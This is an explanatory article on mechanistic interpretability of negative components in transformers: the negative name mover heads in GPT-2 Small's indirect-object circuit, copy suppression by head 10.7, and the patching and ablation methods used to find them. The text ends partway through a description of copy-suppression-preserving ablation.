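# Suppression heads, copy suppression and other negative components in transformer circuits

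## How the parts of a transformer raise and lower the score of a word

A suppression head is a small part of a language model that lowers the score of a word that appeared earlier in the text. Transformer language models, which include GPT-2 and most of its successors, continue a text by scoring every possible next word. Many parts of the network raise or lower those scores, and some lower the score of the right answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported two such parts in GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. They formed during training rather than by design, and researchers have since found similar parts in other models and on other tasks.

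Research on negative components belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations in order to translate them into algorithms that people can understand. The research uses a fairly small set of ideas about how a transformer computes a word's score, and a few experimental methods for identifying what each part contributes.

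### From text to scores

A transformer works on tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, or punctuation marks. "Ralph" may be one token when it has a space in front, but at the start of a paragraph it splits into "R" and "alph". Common first names in the middle of a sentence are usually single tokens, which makes them convenient for experiments. Wang and colleagues gave a model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary".

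At the final "to", the model produces one number for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 numbers in the case of GPT-2. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore changes nothing, and only the gaps between logits matter. As *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) notes, the gap between two logits equals the gap between the two log-probabilities:

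logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln P(Mary) − ln P(John)

The logit difference is the correct answer's score minus the score of a chosen wrong answer. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 Small over 100,000 sentences like the Mary-and-John example. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue against measuring effects in probability, because a part of the network can easily add a fixed amount to a logit but cannot easily do the same to a probability. Adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on how probable the word already was.

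### The residual stream and what writes to it

Logits suit transformers well because of how the network stores its intermediate results. At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out representing the token and its place in the text. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but that all layers pass information through. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The final stream is the starting vector plus everything those heads and MLPs added.

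Each part only adds to the residual stream, so information stays there until a later part adds its negative. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in neurons whose output weights pointed nearly opposite to their input weights, and in heads that seemed to read information and write it back with the sign reversed. They suggested that these parts might help manage memory by freeing up space in a crowded stream.

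An attention head moves information from one position to another, and its work divides into two separable halves. The QK part (for query and key) settles where the head attends. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at the current position and each earlier one, compares them, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. The OV part (for output and value) settles what the head writes once it attends somewhere. If A(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j, and x(j) is the stream at position j, then

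output at i = sum over j of A(i, j) × W_OV × x(j)

where W_OV is a matrix fixed in training. At the final "to", a head might put most of its weight on "Mary" and write a vector computed from what the stream holds there.

Attention weights are never negative, so whether a head raises or lowers a word's score depends on its OV matrix. Multiplying this matrix out gives a table with a column for every token the head might attend to and a row for every token whose logit it might change. The diagonal shows how attending to a token changes that token's own score, and its entries are mostly positive for copying heads and mostly negative for suppression heads. Copying is common. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues counted 10 of 12 heads as copying heads by a related test, which looks for positive eigenvalues in the same table. They warn that the test is only a summary, since a table can have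 all-positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores.

MLP neurons read only from the current position, not from earlier ones. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) nonetheless describes heads and MLPs in the same way, since both add a weighted sum of vectors to the stream. A head uses attention to weight vectors that come from the text, while an MLP uses its neurons' activations to weight fixed parameter vectors, one for each neuron. A head can therefore lower the score of whatever name appears in the sentence, whereas a neuron pushes in a direction learned in training and so tends to act on the same words each time.

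### Reading a component's effect off the logits

The last step applies the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, the logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, each MLP and the starting vector.

Direct logit attribution means reading off those terms. If a head's output at the final "to" has a dot product of 2 with Mary's unembedding vector and −0.5 with John's, the head directly adds 2.5 to the logit difference. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also divides a head's term among the positions it attended to, which shows how much came from "Mary" and how much from "John". The arithmetic is exact only if one ignores layer normalization, which rescales the stream before the unembedding.

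*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used direct logit attribution on a model that places digits in a grid, and found heads that help solve the puzzle by ruling out candidate digits. When a digit was already in a column, one head lowered that digit's logit for every cell of the column and slightly raised it in neighbouring columns. When the digit was missing from the column, the head raised its logit throughout the column.

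Direct logit attribution cannot show influence that runs through other components. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) argues that if a component works mainly through later components, projecting its output onto the vocabulary picks up a side effect, and the interpretation is illusory. The paper adds that many components matter because they shape where later heads attend. Wang and colleagues had already found an example, the S-inhibition heads (S for the subject of the sentence), which stop other heads from attending to "John". These heads help "Mary" outscore "John" by changing attention, so direct logit attribution would miss their main contribution.

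### Removing and swapping parts

To catch indirect effects, researchers interfere with the network and watch the output. The bluntest way is ablation, which replaces a component's output with something uninformative:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. In the running sentence, one would silence a head at the final "to" and see how far Mary's lead over John changes. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, perhaps because later layers rely on the head's average output as a constant.
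- Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over many sentences. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, on the pattern of "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The average no longer carries the information that the answer is Mary, but it still carries the information that a name comes next.
- Resample ablation substitutes the head's output from one other input, for instance the Alice-and-Bob sentence, and repeats this over many such inputs. The replacement is always something the head really produces, which keeps the rest of the network closer to its normal working conditions.

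Activation patching swaps internal values between two runs of a model. Noising takes values from a corrupted sentence (Alice, Bob and Charlie) and puts them into the run on the clean one (Mary and John) to see what breaks. Denoising puts clean values into the corrupted run to see what brings "Mary" back. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two aren't interchangeable, because noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads can supply "Mary" alone, noising one does nothing because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

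Ordinary patching changes a component's effect on everything after it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, swaps a component's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route from one head to the logits. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of routes through a network.

Path patching matters for the study of suppression because it can separate a head's direct effect from the way later heads partly cancel it. If one head writes "Mary" into the residual stream, a later head may read this and write some of it back with the opposite sign. Ordinary patching of the earlier head then changes the later head's behaviour as well, so the measurement combines the direct effect with its partial cancellation.

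### Induction heads and circuits

The best-known component found with these methods is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the score of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) writes the general pattern as [A][B] … [A], which the head makes more likely to continue with [B], whatever A and B are. This requires two heads in different layers. First, a previous-token head writes, at the position of "sat", that the token before it was "cat". Then, at the second "cat", the induction head matches the current token against that information, attends to "sat" and copies it toward the output.

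This simple account leaves out a lot. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it in a two-layer model by running the original text through only the routes it names and unrelated text through the rest. The named routes explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's prediction error. The figure rose to 48.6% when the researchers also allowed for first-layer heads that pass on information about the token at their own position.

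A set of cooperating parts like this is a circuit. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define the term formally by treating the network as a graph, with components as nodes and their connections as edges. A circuit is then a subgraph that carries out a particular computation. The nodes can be individual neurons, whole heads or more abstract features, depending on the study. Wang and colleagues mostly worked with heads, and checked their circuit partly by ablating everything outside it to see whether the model could still do the task.

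### Two meanings of "negative"

Papers use "negative" both for components that lower a word's score and for components that lower the researcher's measure of task performance. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) defines negative heads as heads that primarily reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens, whether or not those tokens are correct. Heimersheim and Nanda use "negative components" for heads that consistently hurt performance, so that noising them raises the model's measured performance on the task. Whether a head meets this second definition depends on the task and on which answer counts as correct.

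Suppose only three tokens could follow "gave a drink to", with logits of 5 for "Mary", 3 for "John" and 2 for "the". One more component then acts on these logits.

| What the extra component does | Mary | John | the | Logit difference | P(Mary) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 84% | 0 |
| Lowers "John" by 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 91% | 0.03 |
| Lowers "Mary" by 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.10 |
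| Raises "John" by 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 71% | 0.08 |
| Lowers both names by 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 79% | 0.04 |

A single suppression head could produce both the row that lowers "John" and the row that lowers "Mary", because it lowers whichever name it attends to. This raises the logit difference when the name is wrong and reduces it when the name is right. McDougall and colleagues give a natural example of the helpful case, in which lowering "love" after "All's fair in love and" makes "war" more likely. The component that raises "John" only copies and suppresses nothing, yet it reduces the logit difference as much as the one that lowers "Mary". A head that "contributes −1 to the logit difference" therefore may not be suppressing anything. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the individual logits as well.

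The logit difference also misses the component that lowers both names equally. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence detects it because it compares two whole probability distributions. It is the average, over all tokens, of the logarithm of the ratio of a token's first probability to its second, weighted by the first probability. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The table compares the output with the extra component to the output without it, much as McDougall and colleagues compare an intact model with an ablated one. But because KL divergence has no sign, it shows that lowering "John" and lowering "Mary" both changed the output without showing which of them helped. It also includes changes unrelated to the task.

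### Prevention and double prevention

Suppressors can act on other suppressors. Philosophers call this pattern double prevention: one event prevents a second, which would otherwise have prevented a third. In the standard case, from Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*, Suzy is flying a bomber toward a target with Billy as her escort. Billy shoots down an enemy fighter far away from her, and Suzy, who notices nothing, drops her bombs as planned. Had Billy not fired, the enemy would have shot Suzy down and the bombing would not have happened. The counterpart in a transformer would be a component that keeps a suppression head from attending to "Mary", and so leaves Mary's logit higher without writing anything toward "Mary" itself.

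Whether Billy's shot is a cause of the bombing is disputed. The bombing would not have happened without it, but no connecting physical process runs from the shot to the bombing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) explains of such cases. Examples also support both sides. In *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, Skow (2023) points out that firing a gun is also double prevention, because the trigger releases the catch that held back the spring, yet pulling the trigger clearly causes the shot.

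## Two attention heads that lower the score of the correct name

Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out to explain how GPT-2 Small performs one ordinary language task from beginning to end. They chose indirect object identification, the task behind the Mary-and-John sentence. While studying it, they found the two heads that lower the correct name's score.

### The task

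In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first clause names Mary and John, and the second repeats John as the subject. Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. A simple rule produces the answer: list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, each in two versions, so that the repeated name came second in the first clause in half the sentences ("Mary and John … John") and first in the other half ("John and Mary … John").

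GPT-2 Small scored the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of the sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. It gave the correct name an average probability of 49%.

These averages include some failures. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) ran the model on all 9 million strings that fit the templates with the repeated name first, and found that it fails for a noticeable share of the names, including Lisa. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used a stricter criterion that required the model to produce the correct name, not just score it above the other one. It did so on 79.7% of 300 prompts. It failed on 93.3% of the prompts where the object was "the keys", compared with 7.5% of those with other objects. Wang and colleagues' circuit is therefore an account of the model's average behaviour on these templates, and the model may behave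 differently on individual sentences.

### From a repeated name to an answer

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the token before was "John" |
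| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and write the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn later heads away from the first |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
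| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers fail |

The computation starts at the second "John", where the duplicate token heads and the induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. An induction head normally predicts the word that followed the first occurrence, here "went", but in this circuit its output matters because it carries the position of the first "John". The S-inhibition heads bring that information to the final "to", where the name movers then attend to "Mary" more than to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. The negative name movers subtract part of what the name movers added.

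If the model finds the answer by eliminating repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the second clause. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model scored the giver's name above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the error rate was only 0.4%.

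The 26-head circuit is probably incomplete. It kept 87% of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average. In a comment under the team's companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, one of the researchers describes a later test using causal scrubbing, which replaces every activation that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with one from another input. About 50% of the logit difference remained, even though the test let the MLPs run normally. The evidence for what individual heads do is stronger than the evidence that the circuit is complete.

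### How the negative heads came to light

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, path-patching each head in turn. They replaced the head's output at the final "to" with its output on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names. This change could reach the logits directly or through MLPs, but not through other attention heads.

For most heads, replacement had little effect on the logit difference. Replacing 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced it, which identified these heads as name movers. Replacing 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it, so the model favoured the correct name more strongly without their contribution.

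Wang and colleagues tested whether the two heads lower "Mary" or raise "John" by comparing each head's attention to a name with how far its output pointed along that name's unembedding vector. Name movers gave the correct name 59% of their attention on average, and the more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its score (correlation above 0.81). The two negative heads also attended to the names, but their outputs pointed in the opposite direction, which lowered the names' scores.

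The copy score tests whether this comes from a head's weights or only from how it behaves in these sentences. Wang and colleagues computed it in four steps:

1. Take the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix, which gives what the head would write if it put all its attention on that name.
3. Apply the final layer normalization and the unembedding to get logits.
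4. Check whether the name is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that pass the check. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

For the negative heads, Wang and colleagues multiplied by the negative of the OV matrix, so that a name the head pushes to the bottom of the ranking appears at the top. The resulting negative copy score was 98%, against 12% for an average head. The two heads therefore lower nearly any name they attend to, whether or not it is the right answer. McDougall and colleagues later found that the heads attend to "Mary", and so lower it, because the name movers have already written "Mary" into the residual stream.

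Removing both heads raises the logit difference much more than removing either one alone. The isolated circuit had a logit difference of about 3.1 with all its heads in place, 3.27 without 10.7, 3.13 without 11.10, and 4.07 without both. When only one head is removed, the other probably compensates by lowering the score of "Mary" more. A researcher who only removed the heads one at a time could conclude that neither mattered much.

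Later work has confirmed that both heads belong to the circuit. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to predict which heads a task uses. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a small number of active features. The method identified both 10.7 and 11.10.

### How the S-inhibition heads redirect attention

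After finding the name movers, Wang and colleagues asked why these heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John". The difference had to come from the query at the final "to" or from the keys at the two names. The key at "Mary" can hold little information about the task, because "Mary" appears early in the sentence and GPT-2's heads can attend only to the current and earlier tokens. The difference therefore probably came from the query.

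Path patching into the name movers' queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Replacing the outputs of all four along this path made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". On average, the four heads give 51% of their attention to the second "John". They write a vector into the residual stream at "to", which the name movers use to compute their queries.

Lowering John's attention score is enough to change the answer. Suppose a name mover attends only to the two names and scores them equally, so that each gets half its attention. If the S-inhibition heads change the query so that John's score drops by 2, Mary's share rises to 88%, although Mary's score has not changed. The name mover then copies mostly "Mary".

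Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads write two signals. The token signal identifies the repeated name, "John", and makes the name movers attend less to it wherever it appears. The position signal identifies where the repeated name first occurred and makes the name movers attend less to that position, whatever name is there.

To separate the two signals, the researchers kept the original sentence but replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from other sentences, in which one or both signals differed. The table gives an example of each kind of sentence for the Mary-and-John case, with the resulting average logit difference. A positive number means that the model still favours the original answer, "Mary", on average.

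| Source of the S-inhibition outputs | Repeated name | Its first position | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | John | second | 3.55 |
| Sarah and Tom … Tom | unrelated | second | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Mary | second | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | John | first | −0.99 |
| Tom and Sarah … Tom | unrelated | first | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Mary | first | −3.16 |

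Reversing only the position signal was enough to make the model prefer "John", while reversing only the token signal was not. A simple sum fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × S_pos + 0.99 × S_tok

S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. S_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. On this measure, position counts for more than twice as much as identity.

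The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so they must get the position of the first one from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues traced this information to the duplicate token heads and induction heads. Replacing those heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the names were in different positions reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as the same change to the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. *InversionView* (2024) supports this for head 5.5, finding that inputs that give nearly the same output agree on where the current name last occurred, but not on what the name is.

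It is less certain what the position signal measures. Adding a longer opening to the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56), so the signal does not depend on counting from the start of the text. Wang and colleagues guessed that it encodes the distance between the two occurrences of the name, though *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object* calls the evidence quite small. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found features that track whether the repeated name came before or after "and". Both accounts are consistent with the result from longer openings.

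Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, suggest that the signal can be as simple as whether to avoid the first name or the second. They trained a single direction in the residual stream at the final token, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, to carry this choice. They then replaced the value along that direction with the value from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order. The model switched to the wrong name 74.8% of the time, compared with 54.8% when they replaced the entire stream at that point.

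The finding about "and" also means that the label "S-inhibition" describes only part of what these heads do. When the repeated name comes after "and", they reduce attention to it, as the label implies. When it comes before "and", they increase attention to the name after "and", which is the correct one. Attention weights sum to one, so both changes have much the same effect on the answer.

### Lowering attention and lowering a logit

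The circuit contains two kinds of inhibition with opposite effects on the task. The S-inhibition heads help "Mary" indirectly, by changing where the name movers attend, which keeps them from copying "John". This may be a case of double prevention. The negative name movers write directly to the output and lower the score of "Mary". Removing both negative heads from the isolated circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, while removing all four S-inhibition heads cut it to 0.24, leaving almost no preference between the names.

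*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of the circuit in which OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled head 10.7 a "subject suppressor" and described it as lowering the subject's logit. That is wrong for these sentences in GPT-2 Small, where the head mainly lowers the indirect object's logit.

The description does fit a head in a larger model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the same overall circuit in GPT-2 Medium, with one active negative head, 19.1. This head attends to the second occurrence of the subject and lowers the subject's logit, which helps the model answer correctly. In their path-patching test, it contributed more to the logit difference than any other head. It also relies on signals from mostly different heads than the name movers do, which may be why it attends to a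 different name. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the larger model can control the two kinds of head separately, but leave open whether size is the reason.

Retraining GPT-2 Small can produce a similar reversal. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained it on sentences with the wrong ending, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes through the data, the average logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now raised the subject's score, and the negative name movers lowered it. So in this case the negative heads lowered whichever name the name movers raised, rather than always lowering the correct name, the indirect object.

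A single head can apparently both redirect the attention of later heads and lower a logit directly. McDougall and colleagues list 8.10, one of the four S-inhibition heads, among the negative heads because of its direct effect on the model's output. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found that one of three inhibition heads, 12.3, writes against the names it attends to, while the other two do not.

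### The hedging guess

Wang and colleagues speculated that a model learns negative heads, even though they lower the score of the right answer, because they help it hedge, which would limit the loss when its prediction is wrong. They did not test this explanation.

The reasoning depends on the training loss, which for each token is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose only two answers are possible. If the model gives one of them a probability of 99%, its loss is 0.01 if that answer is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. At 90%, the losses are 0.11 and 2.3. Lowering the probability from 99% to 90% therefore reduces the average loss if that answer is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

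GPT-2 Small rarely prefers the wrong name in the Mary-and-John sentences, so hedging between the two names would gain little. If the heads do serve to hedge, the benefit must come from other text, where copying an earlier word is more likely to be wrong. McDougall and colleagues later found some support for the hedging idea. The direct effect of head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads make it more so. They caution that this could be a side effect rather than the reason the head formed.

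Chhabra and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Small on correct sentences of the Mary-and-John kind, and the negative heads grew stronger. The average logit difference still rose, to 11.56 after three passes through the data and 26.83 after a hundred. If the negative heads only hedged against mistakes, one might expect this training to weaken them, since the answer always follows the same rule. The result is some evidence against the hedging idea but doesn't rule it out. The name movers grew stronger too, which gives the negative heads more to respond to, and once the correct name is far ahead, there is little loss left for training to reduce by weakening the negative heads.

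Wang and colleagues saw an early sign that these heads do more than handle names. They gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, so the right prediction throughout the second half was the token that had come next the first time. Most of the name movers and backup name movers raised that token's score, and the negative name movers lowered it, even though the text contained no sentences or indirect objects.

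## Copy suppression, step by step

The negative name movers also lowered repeated random tokens, which a rule about names cannot explain. McDougall and colleagues looked for a more general rule by studying one of the two heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text. They concluded in 2023 that the head's main role is to lower the score of any token that earlier layers already predict and that appears earlier in the text. They called this copy suppression. Their 2024 revision added evidence from more models, but the main figures for head 10.7 stayed the same.

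### From "love" to "war"

The sentence "All's fair in love and" should end in "war". McDougall and colleagues divide what happens at "and" into three steps:

1. Prior copying: components in earlier layers copy "love" from the text, so the residual stream that reaches layer 10 already favours "love" as the next word.
2. Attention: head 10.7 computes its query from that stream. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", and the head attends there.
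3. Suppression: the head's OV matrix turns what it reads at "love" into a vector that points away from love's unembedding vector, which lowers love's logit.

The probability of "war" rises only because softmax probabilities must sum to 1, since the head writes nothing toward "war" itself. Suppose "love" has a probability of 50%, "war" has 30%, and all other tokens together have 20%. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 2, "love" falls to 12% and "war" rises to 53%. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post that accompanies the paper, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that GPT-2 Small does continue with "love and love" when they ablate the head.

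The second step sets head 10.7 apart from an induction head. An induction head searches the text for the token the model has just read, here "and", while head 10.7 searches for the token the model is about to produce. Head 10.7 therefore depends on other components to make a prediction first, and it has little to suppress if they predict nothing that appears in the text.

The same steps take place in the Mary-and-John sentences, where the name movers do the copying, but there the copied name is correct, so suppressing it makes the prediction worse. McDougall and colleagues checked the link between the first two steps by replacing only the input that head 10.7 receives from the name movers with their output from a sentence with three unrelated names. The head then gave "Mary" only 0.08 more of its attention than the first "John", on average.

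### Copy suppression in ordinary text

To find out what the head does outside hand-picked sentences, the researchers tested it on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They first mean-ablated the head along separate routes. Removing its direct contribution to the logits raised the model's average loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03. Removing its influence on later components raised the loss by 0.0016, and up to half of that increase came through the other negative head, 11.10. Most of the head's benefit therefore comes from its direct effect on the logits. This effect is small, about a third of one percent of the loss, but the head is only one of 144 in GPT-2 Small.

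They then sampled from the 5% of positions where the head reduced the loss most, which account for half of its total loss-reducing effect. A sampled position counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions, one for each step:

- Just before head 10.7 acts, the model's ten leading predictions included a token from the text.
- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- That token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

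The first condition requires a way to read a prediction from the middle of the network. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through, skipping the remaining layers.

80% of the sampled positions met all three conditions. One passage was about Adobe users who had picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords. After the second "Adobe", the model gave "Adobe" a high probability again, and head 10.7 reduced it, which made "passwords" more likely. In another passage, about a university in Beijing, the head reduced the probability of "Beijing" after "A university in", where the actual next word was "Northeastern".

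The researchers chose the positions where the head helps most, so this test shows only how it behaves there. Over the whole sample, McDougall and colleagues found nearly as many positions where the head raises the loss as where it lowers it. Frequent harm isn't unusual, since most heads in the last three layers do direct harm at more than a quarter of positions, and two do harm at most positions while still helping on average. But head 10.7 lowers many predictions that turn out to be right, so it isn't a detector of mistakes.

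### Two matrices

A sample of text can be unrepresentative, so the researchers also looked for the rule in the head's weights. They multiplied the weights out into two tables, each with a row and a column for every one of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

| | OV matrix | QK matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | W_U W_OV MLP0(W_E) | W_U W_QK MLP0(W_E) |
| A column stands for | a token the head attends to | a token the head could attend to |
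| A row stands for | a token whose logit changes | a token that earlier layers predict |
| An entry gives | the change in the logit | the attention score, before softmax |
| The diagonal shows | how attending to a token changes that token's own logit | how strongly predicting a token draws the head to that same token in the text |

W_U is the unembedding and W_E is the embedding, the matrix that supplies each token's starting vector. MLP0 is the MLP in the first layer. It appears in both formulas because later parts of GPT-2 Small seem to identify a token mainly from this MLP's output rather than from the token's starting vector. When the researchers deleted the starting vectors from the stream just after the first MLP, the average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. They call MLP0(W_E) the effective embedding.

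### What the head writes

If head 10.7 suppresses whatever it attends to, each diagonal entry of the OV matrix should be among the most negative in its column. In the column for "love", for example, the most negative entry should be in the row for "love". For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token's own entry was one of the ten most negative in its column, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance. For 98.86%, it was in the most negative 5%.

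Many of the exceptions are function words. The tokens the head suppresses least include "of", "that", "their", "the", "in", "to" and "a". So the head's rule covers almost all the vocabulary but is weak for some of the most common words in English.

The OV matrix describes an idealised case in which the head attends to a single position that holds information about only one token. In real text, the stream at "love" also carries information about the words before it by layer 10. The researchers therefore collected cases from OpenWebText in which head 10.7 gave at least 10% of its attention to one token. In 78.24% of these cases, that token was among the ten that the head's output from that position suppressed most. The small drop from 84.70% suggests that the weights predict well what the head writes in practice.

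The head also suppresses variants of the word it attends to. In 42% of the cases, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. McDougall and colleagues found that in about 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the attended one. In a passage about America's private prisons, the head attended to "prisons" and most strongly suppressed "prison". In other passages, it attended to "Wrap" and suppressed "wrapping", or attended to "keley", the second half of a split "Berkeley", and suppressed the whole word.

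This happens partly because related words have similar unembedding vectors, so suppressing one also suppresses the other. But the average cosine similarity between these pairs was only 0.520, where 1 means the same direction, and the researchers judged this too low to explain the effect. They suggest that "semantic copy suppression" would be a better name, since the head acts on a word and its variants together.

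### Where the head attends

The QK matrix tests the second step. To build it, the researchers set the query input to one token's unembedding vector, as if the residual stream at "and" held only the prediction "love". They set the key input to the effective embedding of each token in turn. The row for "love" then shows how strongly the head would attend to each token in the vocabulary while the model predicts "love". In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry was on the diagonal, meaning that the head would attend more to the predicted token than to any other.

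A head could also produce a strong diagonal without responding to predictions. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the vector for a token that the model predicts may resemble the vector for a token that it has read. A head that only matches similar vectors could then produce the same result. Duplicate token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, work by this kind of matching.

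As a control, McDougall and colleagues replaced the unembedding vector in the query with the effective embedding, so that both sides represented the token in the same way. If head 10.7 were simply matching tokens, it should have done at least as well as before, but it did much worse. The matching token's median rank in its row was 1st with the unembedding as the query, and between 64th and 79th with the embedding or the effective embedding. Head 3.0, a duplicate token head, showed the opposite pattern. Its matching token ranked 2nd when the query represented the current token and around 1,900th when it represented a predicted one. Head 10.7 is therefore tuned specifically to predictions. The name movers showed neither pattern, and their best median rank in any version of the test was 561st.

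### Removing everything except copy suppression

The two matrices show that the head can perform copy suppression, but not how much of its activity is copy suppression. To measure that, the researchers designed copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA), which removes everything else the head does. If the model's predictions hardly change, the ablation removed little of importance. CSPA restricts the head in two ways.

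The OV restriction limits what the head may write. If r(j) is the vector that the head contributes from position j, and u(j) is the unembedding vector of the token there, scaled to length 1, the restriction replaces r(j) with

r′(j) = min(0, r(j) · u(j)) × u(j)

The dot product measures how far r(j) points along the token's own unembedding. The restriction keeps only that component of r(j) when the dot product is negative, and keeps nothing when it is positive. From the position of "love", the head can therefore write only in the direction opposite to the unembedding of "love".

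The QK restriction limits which positions the head may use. At each point in the text, the researchers used the logit lens to rank the earlier tokens by how strongly the model was predicting them. They kept the contributions from the top 5% and replaced the others with averages. In a passage of 400 tokens, that leaves 20 positions. At "and", the contribution from "love" is kept because the model predicts "love", while the one from "fair" is replaced.

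To score the result, they compared it with removing the head's direct effect altogether:

effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

D_CSPA is the average KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and its predictions with the restricted head. D_MA is the average KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and its predictions when mean ablation removes the head's direct effect. The score is 100% if restricting the head leaves every prediction unchanged, and 0% if it changes the predictions as much, on average, as mean ablation does.

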